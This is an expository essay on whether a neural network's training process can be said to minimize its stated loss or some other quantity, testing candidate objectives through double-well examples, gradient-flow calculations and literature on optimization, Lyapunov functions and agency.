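# Counterfactual robustness as a test of what a training process is really minimizing

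## Why can one training run not show what training is minimizing?

A neural network acquires its abilities through training, in which a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many thousands of times, to reduce a measure of error chosen by the programmer. Many other quantities also fall during the same adjustments, including some that nobody had in mind, so a single run can't settle which one training is really minimizing. One proposal for choosing among them is the robustness test. The test is to consider how training would have gone with a different starting point, data, random choices and settings, and take the true objective to be the quantity that falls consistently across all these alternatives.

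The question arose in practice long before modern networks. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, a machine that sorted images into two classes and adjusted its coefficients slightly after each mistake. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) points out that researchers now recognize this correction rule as a way of descending a suitable objective function. Because the rule can be fully specified without mentioning an objective, someone has to work out which objective fits it.

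### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. The stated loss, L, is the function the programmer wrote to measure how badly the network does on the data at each setting of the weights. For a language model, L is usually high when the network gave little probability to the word that actually came next. If each setting of the weights is a location in a landscape, L is the height at that location. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope in the direction of each weight, and together these slopes form an arrow that points in the steepest uphill direction.

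Gradient descent takes repeated steps the opposite way:

w(next) = w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If the steps are short enough, each one lowers the loss L. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the exact condition, which is that η must be below 2/β, where β is a cap on how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. Every step then reduces L by at least η(1 − ηβ/2) times the squared length of the gradient, so progress stops only where the gradient is zero. Real networks often violate this condition. *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (Cohen, 2026) shows an image classifier whose loss rises for a while midway through training and then comes back down.

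Theorists remove this complication by shrinking the steps until the weights move continuously, a limit called gradient flow: dw/dt = −∇L(w). Under gradient flow the loss can never rise. That makes it the most favorable setting for testing whether one can infer the objective from a single run, since neither noise nor overlong steps can cause any ambiguity.

In practice, the full gradient takes a lot of computation, so the program estimates it at each step from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. The seed is the number that fixes such random choices. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. A run is one execution of training with the starting weights, data, seed and hyperparameters fixed.

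Programmers sometimes add a term to the loss, called a regularizer, to favor certain kinds of solutions, such as those with small weights. An implicit regularizer is a quantity that training tends to keep low although nobody put it in the loss. In an example from Cohen's talk, long steps make the weights bounce from side to side across steep valleys of the loss landscape, and the bouncing on average pushes them toward places where the valley is less sharply curved. So there are serious candidate objectives (quantities someone might propose as what training is really minimizing) besides the stated loss.

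### One curve, many falling quantities

A network with a single weight, x, is enough to show the difficulty. Let the loss be

L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4

The graph of L has two equally deep wells, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hump of height 1/4 between them at x = 0. The slope is L′(x) = x³ − x, and gradient flow changes the weight x at the rate dx/dt = x − x³. A run that starts to the right of zero ends at 1, and a run that starts to the left ends at −1.

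In a run that starts at x = 1.5 and ends at x = 1, the loss falls from 0.391 to zero and the size of the slope falls from 1.875 to zero. The weight x and its squared distance from the endpoint, (x − 1)², also fall. Someone who saw only this run could propose any of the four as the thing being minimized, just as someone who saw an animal walk to a pond once couldn't tell whether it wanted water or shade. The four can be told apart with runs from two more starting points.

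| Start | End | Loss L | Size of the slope | x | (x − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | falls, 0.391 to 0 | falls, 1.875 to 0 | falls, 1.5 to 1 | falls, 0.25 to 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | falls, 0.245 to 0 | rises from 0.099 to 0.385, then falls to 0 | rises, 0.1 to 1 | falls, 0.81 to 0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | falls, 0.141 to 0 | rises from 0.375 to 0.385, then falls to 0 | falls, −0.5 to −1 | rises, 2.25 to 4 |

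Only the loss falls in all three rows. Which other candidates one can rule out depends on which alternative runs one tries. The run from 0.1 does not rule out (x − 1)², and the run from −0.5 does not rule out x. The run from −0.5 is evidence against the slope only because the slope rises by about a hundredth, which a noisy measurement would miss.

The reason that so many quantities fall along one run is a line of calculus. If F is any smooth function of the weights, then along a gradient-flow run

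dF/dt = −∇F · ∇L

so F falls wherever the dot product of the two gradients is positive, that is, wherever they point less than 90 degrees apart. At any one moment half of all possible directions for ∇F meet this demand, however many weights the network has. And the demand applies only on the curve that the run traced out. Everywhere else F can take whatever values one likes. Since the loss falls all the way, the curve never crosses itself, and one could even invent a function that equals minus the elapsed training time along the curve and anything at all away from it. It would fall perfectly steadily.

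One might reply that a quantity can fall without the process being a descent on it. But the mathematics gives the impostors more than that. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that whenever an update g makes an acute angle with y, the downhill direction of some function, the update is exactly steepest descent on that function under some other way of measuring distance between weights. Their construction is explicit. It uses the matrix

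M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying M by g gives back y, so g = M⁻¹y, which is a downhill step in the geometry that M defines. The only condition is that yᵀg be positive, in other words that the function be falling. Nor does it have to fall at every moment: a rule that loses ground now and then still qualifies, provided that the function is lower after some fixed stretch of time, because its running average then falls steadily.

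In the double well, this amounts to a variable learning rate. The speed x − x³ equals −[x(x + 1)/2] · 2(x − 1), and 2(x − 1) is the slope of (x − 1)². The run from 1.5 is therefore exactly a descent on (x − 1)² with a learning rate that falls from 1.875 toward 1. This description fails for the third run, which starts from −0.5, because the factor x(x + 1)/2 starts at −0.125 and a negative learning rate makes the run climb (x − 1)².

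Forbidding such changes of geometry would single out L only if we knew the velocity of the weights everywhere, which is far more than one run supplies. With that knowledge and the ordinary distance between weights, only L, up to an added constant, has a slope equal to minus the velocity. But many networks are trained with Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) writes Adam's step, momentum aside, as the gradient multiplied by a diagonal matrix. Under ordinary distances, that step is in general not steepest descent on L, so we would have to conclude that Adam does not minimize the loss it lowers so effectively. Few people would accept that conclusion, and allowing other geometries to accommodate Adam also allows the alternatives to L again.

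### The argument that the gradient is the true objective

In 2020, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, proposed an alternative to the loss as the quantity that training might be minimizing. He described training as delegation, in which a person who wants a low loss hands the job to gradient descent. The question is then whether gradient descent is minimizing the loss or something merely correlated with it.

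Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times its slope, so the weights stop changing exactly when every slope is zero. That happens at the lowest point of the landscape, but also at local minima (the bottoms of shallower valleys), at saddle points, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, and at the tops of hills. Harris argued that gradient descent treats all these points as equally good, although the designer does not. He added up the absolute sizes of all the slopes, called the sum G, and observed that whenever G is above zero, the procedure applies a correction in proportion to it. He concluded that gradient descent is really minimizing G, not L.

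Harris illustrated this with two optimizers that are identical except for their starting weights. Optimizer A starts in the basin of the global minimum and B in the basin of a local one. B ends with a higher loss, but G goes to zero for both. In Harris's terms, the two are equally capable at their true objective, but A is better aligned with ours. Adding 0.1x to the double-well loss reproduces this case. A run from x = 1.5 then stops near x = 0.946, and a run from x = −0.5 stops near x = −1.047. The slope is zero at both points, but the loss is about 0.2 lower at the second. A third optimizer, C, keeps a constant learning rate and circles the global minimum without landing on it. Both G and the loss stay above their minimum, which Harris read as a failure of capability.

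One commenter thought it would be better to look for the stable equilibria of the process and call them that. Harris agreed that this was reasonable, and said his objective was not unique, since multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant would give one that served equally well. The same commenter raised the possibility of adding random jumps that shrink over time. Harris answered that the jumps would change the true objective, so on his view even a small change to the algorithm can change the goal. After a comment from a reader named Charlie, he also accepted that he had claimed the wrong form for the objective, and said he was working on a correction. He later put his disagreement with his own post at around 20 percent.

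The natural repair is to replace G by the gradient norm ‖∇L‖, the ordinary length of the gradient. It is zero at exactly the same places, so Harris's argument carries over unchanged. It is also easy to test. Under gradient flow,

d/dt ½‖∇L‖² = −∇Lᵀ H ∇L

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L and records how the landscape curves. If it curves upward along the gradient, like the floor of a valley, the norm falls. If it curves downward, like the shoulder of a hill, the norm rises. In the double well the curvature is 3x² − 1, which is negative whenever x lies within 0.577 of zero, and this is why the slope nearly quadruples at first in the run from 0.1.

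The hilltop at x = 0 is the hardest case for the proposal. The slope there is zero, the smallest magnitude it can have, yet a run that starts at x = 0.1 moves away from it. A process that descended ½(L′)² would instead follow dx/dt = −(3x² − 1)(x³ − x), and from x = 0.1 it would move to the hilltop and stay there.

Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2020) discuss such a process, which minimizes the gradient norm, in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, as a way to find saddles and maxima as well as minima. Its update uses H∇L where gradient descent uses ∇L. They note that gradient descent almost surely ends only at points with no downward curvature, even though its update is also zero at saddles and maxima. One of their examples is a function of two variables that equals x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 40 along the line y = 0. Its gradient is zero only at x = −3.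 At x = √2 the gradient norm has a local minimum well above zero, and a method that works by reducing the norm can get stuck there. Gradient flow from the same point continues to x = −3, and the slope grows from about 3.3 to about 14.7 along the way before falling to zero.

So Harris moved too quickly from where a process can stop to what it is minimizing. The gradient norm measures how fast the loss is falling, since dL/dt = −‖∇L‖². His two optimizers still count against the stronger claim, not at issue here, that training finds the lowest possible loss.

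In real networks, whether training appears to minimize the gradient norm depends on which run one looks at. In the small networks of *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026), the norm of the first layer's gradient shrank steadily over 250 passes through the data, so those runs cannot show whether training was minimizing the gradient norm or the loss. Defazio reports the opposite for a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens (word fragments). Its gradient norm more than doubled toward the end of training, a rise that a run of 10 billion tokens would have been too short to show. Defazio traces the rise to an interaction between the schedule that lowers the learning rate, the layers that rescale signals inside the network, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A corrected form of weight decay largely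 removed the rise. In image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the same correction removed the late jump but left a slow upward drift throughout training.

Defazio's curves don't settle the question alone, because noise dominates minibatch gradients in this kind of training. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) looked at the gradient of the loss over the full dataset and ruled out estimation error as the explanation for their results. On ImageNet, the loss settled after each cut in the learning rate while the gradient norm stayed roughly the same. In case those runs had been too short, they then ran 300 passes at a small constant learning rate. The loss dropped substantially, but the norm did not. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the norm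 could go to zero, so testing only on that dataset would have favored Harris's candidate.

### What survives a change of starting point

Harris himself later put more weight on varied conditions. In comments about artificial agents, he proposed that an agent's objective is any function consistent with its actions in every possible environment. He warned that a function that fits only the environments someone has tried may be an artifact of that limited set.

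For the double well, varying the start does a good deal. It eliminates x, the size of the slope and (x − 1)², and it keeps L. It also keeps 2L + 3 and L², which is harmless, because these rank every pair of weights just as L does. But it keeps less innocent candidates too. Consider (|x| − 1)², the squared distance to the nearer of the two wells. Away from x = 0, where it has a kink, its rate of change under gradient flow is

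−2|x|(|x| + 1)(|x| − 1)²

which is negative everywhere except at the bottoms of the wells. From 1.5, from 0.1, from −0.5 and from every other start that moves at all, this quantity falls without interruption.

The squared distance to the nearest solution ranks weights differently from L. The loss is 0.141 at x = 0.5 and 0.230 at x = 1.4, so 0.5 is better by the loss, but the squared distances are 0.25 and 0.16, which reverses the order. "Training lowers the error" and "training brings the weights closer to the nearest solution" are therefore different hypotheses about this process. Both quantities fall from every starting point from which training moves the weight, so no choice of starting point can decide between them. The same problem arises without the kink in the squared distance. The function (x² − 1)²(1 + x²) is smooth everywhere, also falls from all those starting points, and also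 ranks some weights differently from L.

A well-known example of the same kind in physics is the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out in a body whose surface stays at zero degrees. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, points out that two quantities fall along every solution: the total squared steepness of the temperature and the total squared temperature. The process is steepest descent on the first under the usual measure of distance, and on the second under a different one. Bárta's theorem covers any strict Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that falls whenever the system is moving. Under mild conditions, and away from its resting points, the system follows steepest descent on that function under a suitable measure of distance, and more than one such measure exists.

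Many more candidate functions remain than these examples suggest. *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2022) shows that one can choose in advance how fast the function falls at each point of a bounded region, as long as the region excludes the states to which the system can return under arbitrarily small nudges. In the double well, those states are the three resting points, −1, 0 and 1. So for any smooth choice of how fast the function falls between 0.1 and 0.9, some function falls at that rate there and also falls along every run of the system. Running the system from more starting points cannot rule out any of these functions, because they all fall from every starting point already. Changing the data might rule some out, because the data determine where the wells are.

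## What exactly does the robustness test say?

Changing the data, unlike changing the starting weights, also changes the stated loss, which complicates the test. A precise statement of the test must therefore specify what a candidate may depend on, as well as which runs count and what it means for a quantity to fall.

A variation set is a collection of possible runs, each with its own starting weights, dataset D, seed and hyperparameters, together with a probability weight for each run. A candidate objective is a function F(w, D) of the weights and the data. Its pass rate is the probability that it falls in a run drawn at random from the variation set:

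pass rate of F = Pr[F(w, D) falls during the run]

According to the robustness test, the true objective is the candidate with a pass rate of 1, or very nearly 1. The pass rate must exclude runs that start at a resting point, such as x = 0 in the double well, because no candidate's value can fall in them. In practice, one can only estimate the pass rate from a sample. If a candidate passes all twenty runs in a sample, its true pass rate could still be as low as 86 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

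### When does a quantity count as falling?

The strictest reading is that F must fall at every step. The loss always falls under gradient flow, but in real training it often rises for a while, and minibatch noise is not the only reason. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) removed that noise by training networks on the full dataset at each step, and the loss still went up and down over short stretches while falling consistently over long ones. The loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, shows how this can start. Each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so once S exceeds 2/η, x changes sign and grows in size at every step, and the loss rises. In a network, these oscillations then move the weights to a region of lower curvature, and the loss comes back down. The strictest reading would therefore fail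 the stated loss in most such runs, for a reason that has little to do with what training minimizes.

Comparing only the start of a run with its end would make the test too lenient. In the double-well run from 0.1, the slope rises before it falls, but it would pass because it ends lower than it started. It would pass from every other start too, because every run ends where the slope is zero. The test would then no longer rule out Harris's candidate, because it would ignore the middle of the run.

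A compromise is to average F over a moving window of time and require that average to fall. In the run starting at 0.1, the slope rises for about 1.95 units of time, and its average falls throughout only if the window is longer than about 3.4 units. For a run starting at 0.01, the window must be at least about 6.9 units. No single window length works for the slope from every starting point, whereas the loss under gradient flow passes without averaging.

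*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) works out the path that the averaged weights follow in real networks. They move in the downhill direction of the loss, minus any part of that direction that would push the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights) above 2/η. If P∇L is the part of the gradient that remains, the loss along this path changes at the rate −η‖P∇L‖², so it never increases. The paper calls the loss along this path a hidden progress metric.

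This differs slightly from averaging the losses that a program records. The bouncing weights sit partway up the walls of the valley, so the recorded loss is higher than the loss at the averaged weights. If the weights bounce along one direction with variance σ², the excess is about σ²/η, and it can grow for a while even as the loss on the valley floor falls. The bouncing also builds up and dies down in a slower cycle. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the central flow averages over both timescales, while several later approximations average over only the fast one and so keep more detail about the cycle. The average recorded loss over a window of only a few bounces would rise during each build-up. The windowed reading is the most sensible for real runs, but one should fix the window before looking at the candidates.

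### Fixed functions and objective rules

To see what happens when the data vary, let a number a stand for the dataset, and let the loss be

L_a(x) = (x² − a)²/4

The wells are now at −√a and √a, and the original double well is the case a = 1. Suppose two runs start at x = 1.2. With a = 1 the weight moves down to 1, and with a = 4 it moves up to 2.

| Candidate | a = 1, from 1.2 to 1 | a = 4, from 1.2 to 2 |
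|---|---|---|
| (\|x\| − 1)² | falls, 0.04 to 0 | rises, 0.04 to 1 |
| L_1, whatever the data | falls, 0.048 to 0 | rises, 0.048 to 2.25 |
| (\|x\| − √a)² | falls, 0.04 to 0 | falls, 0.64 to 0 |
| L_a | falls, 0.048 to 0 | falls, 1.638 to 0 |

The squared distance to the nearest well passed under every change of starting point, but it fails when the data change. The original loss also fails if one keeps computing it from the old data. No fixed function of x can pass. Every weight between 1 and 2 moves down when a = 1 and up when a = 4, so a function that falls in one case rises in the other.

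An objective rule, meaning a recipe that assigns a function of the weights to each dataset, can pass the test. The stated loss is such a rule, since "the average error on the training data" is a different function for each dataset. For a fair comparison, its rivals must also be allowed to change with the data. The rival in the third row is also a rule, and it passes for every positive a, by the same calculation as for a = 1. So varying the data rules out the fixed functions in this example but can't distinguish lowering the loss from approaching the nearest solution.

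The same two rules compete in a problem that people actually solve by gradient descent, least-squares regression, which chooses weights to make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. Let w\* be the best-fitting weights. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) uses the identity

∇L(w) · (w − w\*) = 2(L(w) − L(w\*))

It follows that under gradient flow, half the squared distance to w\* shrinks at a rate equal to twice the gap between the current loss and its minimum. So for any dataset, the distance falls whenever the loss is above its minimum. Minibatch noise adds a term that increases the distance, but the distance still falls on average as long as L(w)(1 − ηK/2) is greater than L(w\*), where η is the learning rate and K is an upper bound on the squared length of the inputs. When η is small, this condition holds for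 all but the last part of training.

### Trivial candidates

Some candidates for F do well for reasons that tell us nothing about training. A constant, for example, would pass a test that required only that F never increase. The robustness test excludes constants by requiring F to decrease. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* uses the weaker condition, defining a Lyapunov function as one that never increases along a system's path, so constants qualify.

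The negative of the step count is harder to dismiss, since it goes down at every step of every run, whatever the data, seed or learning rate. The definition of a candidate excludes it because F may depend only on the weights and the data.

However, the weights sometimes keep a count of their own. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, proposed writing a neuron's weights as w = g v/‖v‖, so that the number g sets their size and the vector v only their direction. Making v longer changes nothing in the network's output, so the gradient with respect to v is always at right angles to v. By Pythagoras, each step then makes v longer:

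‖v(next)‖ = √(1 + c²) ‖v‖

where c is the length of the step divided by the length of v. A step a tenth as long as v lengthens it by about half a percent. So −‖v‖ is a function of the weights, and it falls at every step at which v moves at all. On the every-step reading it does better than the stated loss.

*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) proves that the gradient is perpendicular to any weights whose overall scale has no effect on the network, so the same result applies to several common ways of rescaling signals between layers. ‖v‖ need not grow at every step with Adam or with momentum (which carries part of earlier steps into the next one), although Salimans and Kingma still saw the same general effect with Adam. Weight decay can reverse the growth, and in the limit of gradient flow the growth disappears, because a continuous motion at right angles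 to v leaves its length unchanged. But a variation set restricted to plain gradient descent with ordinary step sizes would give −‖v‖ a perfect score.

Another trivial candidate is the outcome itself. *Defining optimization*, a page on the search for a formal definition, notes that for any path a system takes, one could argue that it was optimizing for the place where it ended up. This objection has some force in the double well. Under gradient flow the current weight determines the final one, so the squared distance to wherever the run will end is a legitimate function of x, namely (|x| − 1)². Minibatch noise weakens the objection, because two runs can then pass through the same weights on the same data and end in different places, and no function of the weights and data alone can give the distance to both.

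### What happens when the loss changes?

A more direct way to expose a candidate like −‖v‖ is the retargeting check, which means replacing the stated loss with a different one, training again, and seeing which candidates follow the change. If someone reverses the sign of the loss, training will make the network's predictions as bad as it can, but the length of v will grow just as before. Since −‖v‖ falls in both cases, it can't explain why training improves the network in one and ruins it in the other.

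The check also distinguishes the loss from the distance to the nearest well. We can replace the double well with a loss whose slope is x(x − 1)(x − 3), which has wells at 0 and 3 and a hump at 1. A run from 1.2 goes to 3, even though the well at 0 is closer at the start. The loss falls throughout the run, but the squared distance to the nearest well rises from 1.44 to 2.25 as the weight moves to 1.5, the midpoint between the wells, before falling. In the family L_a, the distance passed the check because the hump was always exactly halfway between the wells. Every loss in the family has this symmetry, so changing a could not have revealed its role.

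Still, some rivals follow every change that one is likely to make. Take the stated loss plus a small multiple of the squared gradient norm, L + ε‖∇L‖². Under gradient flow this sum changes at the rate

−‖∇L‖² − 2ε ∇Lᵀ H ∇L

which is negative away from resting points as long as the curvature never drops below −1/(2ε). With ε = 0.1 the condition holds for both a = 1 and a = 4. The sum is not just the loss in disguise, either. For a = 1 the loss is slightly lower at x = 1.41 than at x = 0 (0.244 against 0.25), but the sum is much higher there (0.438 against 0.25). One can write down the same recipe for any new loss whose curvature has a suitable lower limit, so changing the loss within that class never catches it out. Retargeting eliminates candidates that have no proper connection to the loss, but it can't choose among rules built out of the loss.

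### Flint's optimizing systems

The robustness test closely resembles an idea in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay about what makes a physical process, from a growing tree to a team building a house, count as optimization. Flint's first example is a short program that starts from an estimate of 1.0 and finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², which is four times the loss L_2. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone interfered with it this way.

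Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any point in a broad basin of attraction toward a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. He measures its robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. A system is retargetable if a tiny change would turn it into an equally good optimizing system with a different target. His program is highly retargetable, since changing the 2 in the formula to a 3 makes it find the square root of three. A ball rolling into a valley is not, because you would have to reshape the valley to send it elsewhere.

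Flint takes the program's basin to be every number that the computer can represent, but the basin is smaller than that. A slightly negative starting estimate leads to minus the square root of two, and a starting estimate of exactly zero stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. With Flint's step size of 0.001, any starting estimate above about 22.4 overshoots by more at each step and grows without limit. The definition still holds, because it allows a target set with several members and assumes that every basin has an edge. But the example shows how easy it is to overestimate the range of conditions under which a process moves toward its target, even when the process is only four lines of arithmetic.

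The main difference between the robustness test and Flint's definition is that the test is supposed to identify an objective, while the definition identifies only a target set. A target set records where a system ends up, and an objective also ranks all the places it passes through. In the double well, the loss and the squared distance to the nearest well have the same lowest points, so both fit the target set {−1, 1} equally well. Flint doesn't need to tell them apart, because he wants to know whether a system is optimizing at all. Disturbances during the run matter less to the comparison than one might expect. Plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps no record of the past except the weights, so overwriting them mid-run is equivalent to starting a new run from the new values. An optimizer with momentum also keeps a record of past gradients, so the two interventions can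 have different results.

Flint excludes trivial cases by requiring the target set to be small compared with the basin. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, but they started inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* formalizes this for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern of cells is robust for a property, within a set of surroundings, if the grid reaches that property in every one of those surroundings. The property "any pattern whatsoever" then qualifies, much as a constant would pass a test that only required a quantity not to increase. The essay proposes looking for the smallest property that still qualifies, but it leaves open how to measure size.

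The same essay suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict. A machine that computes whatever is written on its input tape is easy to retarget, but this also means it isn't robust to surroundings that alter the tape. Training data are like the tape. If the candidate is a fixed function, changing a from 1 to 4 changes the target, so a failure shows only that the target moved. If the candidate is a rule, it should still hold after the same change. We therefore have to decide which kind of candidate we are testing before a change of data can count for or against it.

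### Would training adapt if its effects were different?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

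The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese 70 percent of the time and going left 30 percent. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start going left. The experimenter can also test what the mouse is after by cutting the connection between its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

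A training process does count as an agent under this informal definition, if we treat the final weights as its action and the dataset as part of what determines how that action affects the loss. When *a* changes from 1 to 4, a run that starts at 1.2 ends at 2 instead of 1. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. They consider the training process an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts after training. They treat a thermostat similarly. It would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

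They prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, but the proof assumes, among other things, that an agent always chooses the best available option and breaks ties in a fixed order. Gradient descent does neither. The starting weight decides which of two equally deep wells a run ends in, and it can leave a run in the shallower of two unequal wells, as with Harris's optimizer B. To apply the procedure to training, one would have to replace "best" with something like "best within reach of this starting weight."

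Cutting connections is still useful because it can separate a goal from its side effects when both pass the robustness test. Suppose a program trains an image classifier on the usual loss and also reports the share of images it gets wrong. Both numbers go down in nearly every run. Changing how the program counts mistakes, while leaving the loss alone, has no effect on the trained weights, whereas changing the loss produces different ones. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a score that would help less here. When a system's goal is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function on a list of candidates achieves, which resembles choosing the candidate with the best pass rate. But the paper also observes that an agent directed at an outcome next week must also be directed at outcomes tomorrow, so the score can pick up means as well as ends.

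Cutting connections works only for quantities that one can change separately. Kenton and colleagues require the variables in their models to be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. A mistake counter and a loss can meet this requirement, but a loss L and L + ε‖∇L‖² cannot, because fixing L as a function of the weights also fixes its gradient and therefore the sum.

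## Which variations should count?

A candidate's pass rate depends on which runs the variation set contains and how heavily each run counts. Suppose gradient flow in the double well starts from a weight drawn evenly between −2 and 2. The loss then passes in every run, (x − 1)² in 75 percent, the size of the slope in 71 percent and x in 50 percent. If the starting weight is drawn from between −0.5 and 0.5 instead, the loss still passes in every run, but (x − 1)² passes in only 50 percent and the size of the slope in none. The weighting doesn't affect the pass rate of a candidate that always falls. In real training, though, even the stated loss sometimes fails to fall, so the result can depend on the choice of runs.

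### From starting weights to architecture

Changing the starting weights is the least controversial variation, because the program, the data and the loss all stay the same. It distinguishes the loss from quantities tied to one region, such as x, but not from the squared distance to the nearest well. Programmers usually draw starting weights from a narrow range near zero, so rerunning with new ones explores less of the landscape than one might think.

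Changing the random seed also leaves the loss function unchanged. It rules out quantities that fell only because the data arrived in a particular order. The seeds should be chosen at random, because someone who deliberately picked a bad batch order could make otherwise ordinary training go wrong.

Changing the training data rules out fixed functions, but it also changes the stated loss. It can also expose a quantity that looks robust only because it responds to very little. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined a measure that researchers use to predict how well a trained network will do on unseen data. It combines the size of the weights with the amount of random disturbance they can withstand. Small changes to the optimizer or the learning rate affected it less than many other measures. But it took nearly the same values on three image collections of different difficulty, even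 though the networks' error rates clearly differed.

The learning rate and the batch size don't change the stated loss, but they change the path the weights take. With a learning rate of 0.7, a run in the double well that starts at 1.5 jumps to 0.1875, then climbs back and settles at 1. The loss falls at every step, but the squared distance to the nearest well rises from 0.25 to 0.66 on the first step. On the every-step reading, a large learning rate therefore separates these two candidates, which no choice of starting weight could do under gradient flow. It doesn't separate the loss from every other candidate, since L + 0.1(L′)² also falls at every step of this run. The batch size mainly affects how noisy the steps are, so varying it can detect quantities that fall only when the noise is high or only when it is low.

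Changing the optimizer rules out candidates that belong to one update rule, such as −‖v‖, which falls reliably under plain gradient descent but not under Adam. Zhang and Louis found another case, the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route through a network and combines the results over all routes. They trained the same image classifier with two optimizers at the same learning rate. Under gradient descent with momentum, the path norm slowly declined once the network had classified every training image correctly. Under Adam, it rose about a hundredfold and was still rising after that point. Someone who had tried only the first optimizer might have concluded that late training minimizes the path norm.

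Changing the architecture, meaning the network's layout, is the most extreme variation. A three-layer network has weights that a two-layer network lacks, so a function of the smaller network's weights is undefined for the larger one. Only a rule that applies to both networks, such as "the average error on the training data," can be compared across them.

### Is a run with another learning rate still the same process?

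If we identify a training process by its code, the learning rate is an input to the program, and a run with a different learning rate is the same process under different conditions. This fits how people train networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of image classifiers with a schedule that cut the learning rate to a tenth after 60,000 steps and again after 90,000. If every learning rate defined its own process, a run that went through both cuts would be three processes in a row. Identifying a process by its code favors candidates that don't depend on the settings, because the same F(w, D) has to fall at every learning rate.

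But the programmer decides what to write into the code and what to leave as an input. One programmer might fix the learning rate in the code, and another might include an option to choose between gradient descent and Adam. Training software often takes the loss as an input. In that case "the same code", taken literally, would cover runs with entirely different losses, and no particular loss could pass the test.

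The alternative is to identify a process by its code and its settings together. One reason to do so is that the update w − η∇L(w) is a different function of the weights for each η, so changing η can change where the run ends. From x = 1.5 in the double well, a learning rate of 0.7 takes the run to 1, and a learning rate of 0.9 takes it to −1. At exactly 0.8, the first step lands on the local maximum at zero and the run stays there.

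There is also evidence that a quantity can matter under some settings and not others. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that penalizing large weights often improves a network's results, although weight size does not reliably predict how different networks will perform. They still found weight size informative in some regimes, such as gradient descent with weight decay. A test that required the same behavior under every setting might reject such a quantity even where it matters.

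If the settings count as part of the training process, the test admits candidates suited to one configuration, such as −‖v‖ for plain gradient descent. There is also no obvious place to stop adding to the process, since the seed and starting weights are fixed before a run begins too. Including them as well leaves only a single run in the variation set.

Training runs with different settings can also behave identically. For networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights, Zhang and Louis prove that two recipes produce the same predictions at every step. One keeps the learning rate and weight decay constant, and the other raises the learning rate exponentially while adjusting the weight decay to match. The size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude, but someone who cares about what the network does rather than its internal numbers has reason to count the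 two recipes as one process.

The philosopher of science James Woodward offers a useful guide in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), which analyzes explanation in terms of interventions, or idealized experimental changes. An intervention has to change a property of an individual that remains the same individual. Giving a patient a drug meets this condition, but turning a raven into a trout does not, because we have no coherent idea of what that would involve. Similarly, he points out that a law describing both plastic and copper springs covers more kinds of spring, but this does not mean it has survived a change from plastic to copper, since there may be no way to make that change with the law holding throughout.

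By this standard the learning rate is a condition of the process, because a programmer can alter it slightly mid-run and the same run continues. The same is true of the batch size, the data and the amount of momentum. Adding a layer is more like replacing the spring. Switching from gradient descent to Adam falls somewhere in between, since a programmer can do it mid-run but ordinary programs have no setting that changes gradually from one to the other.

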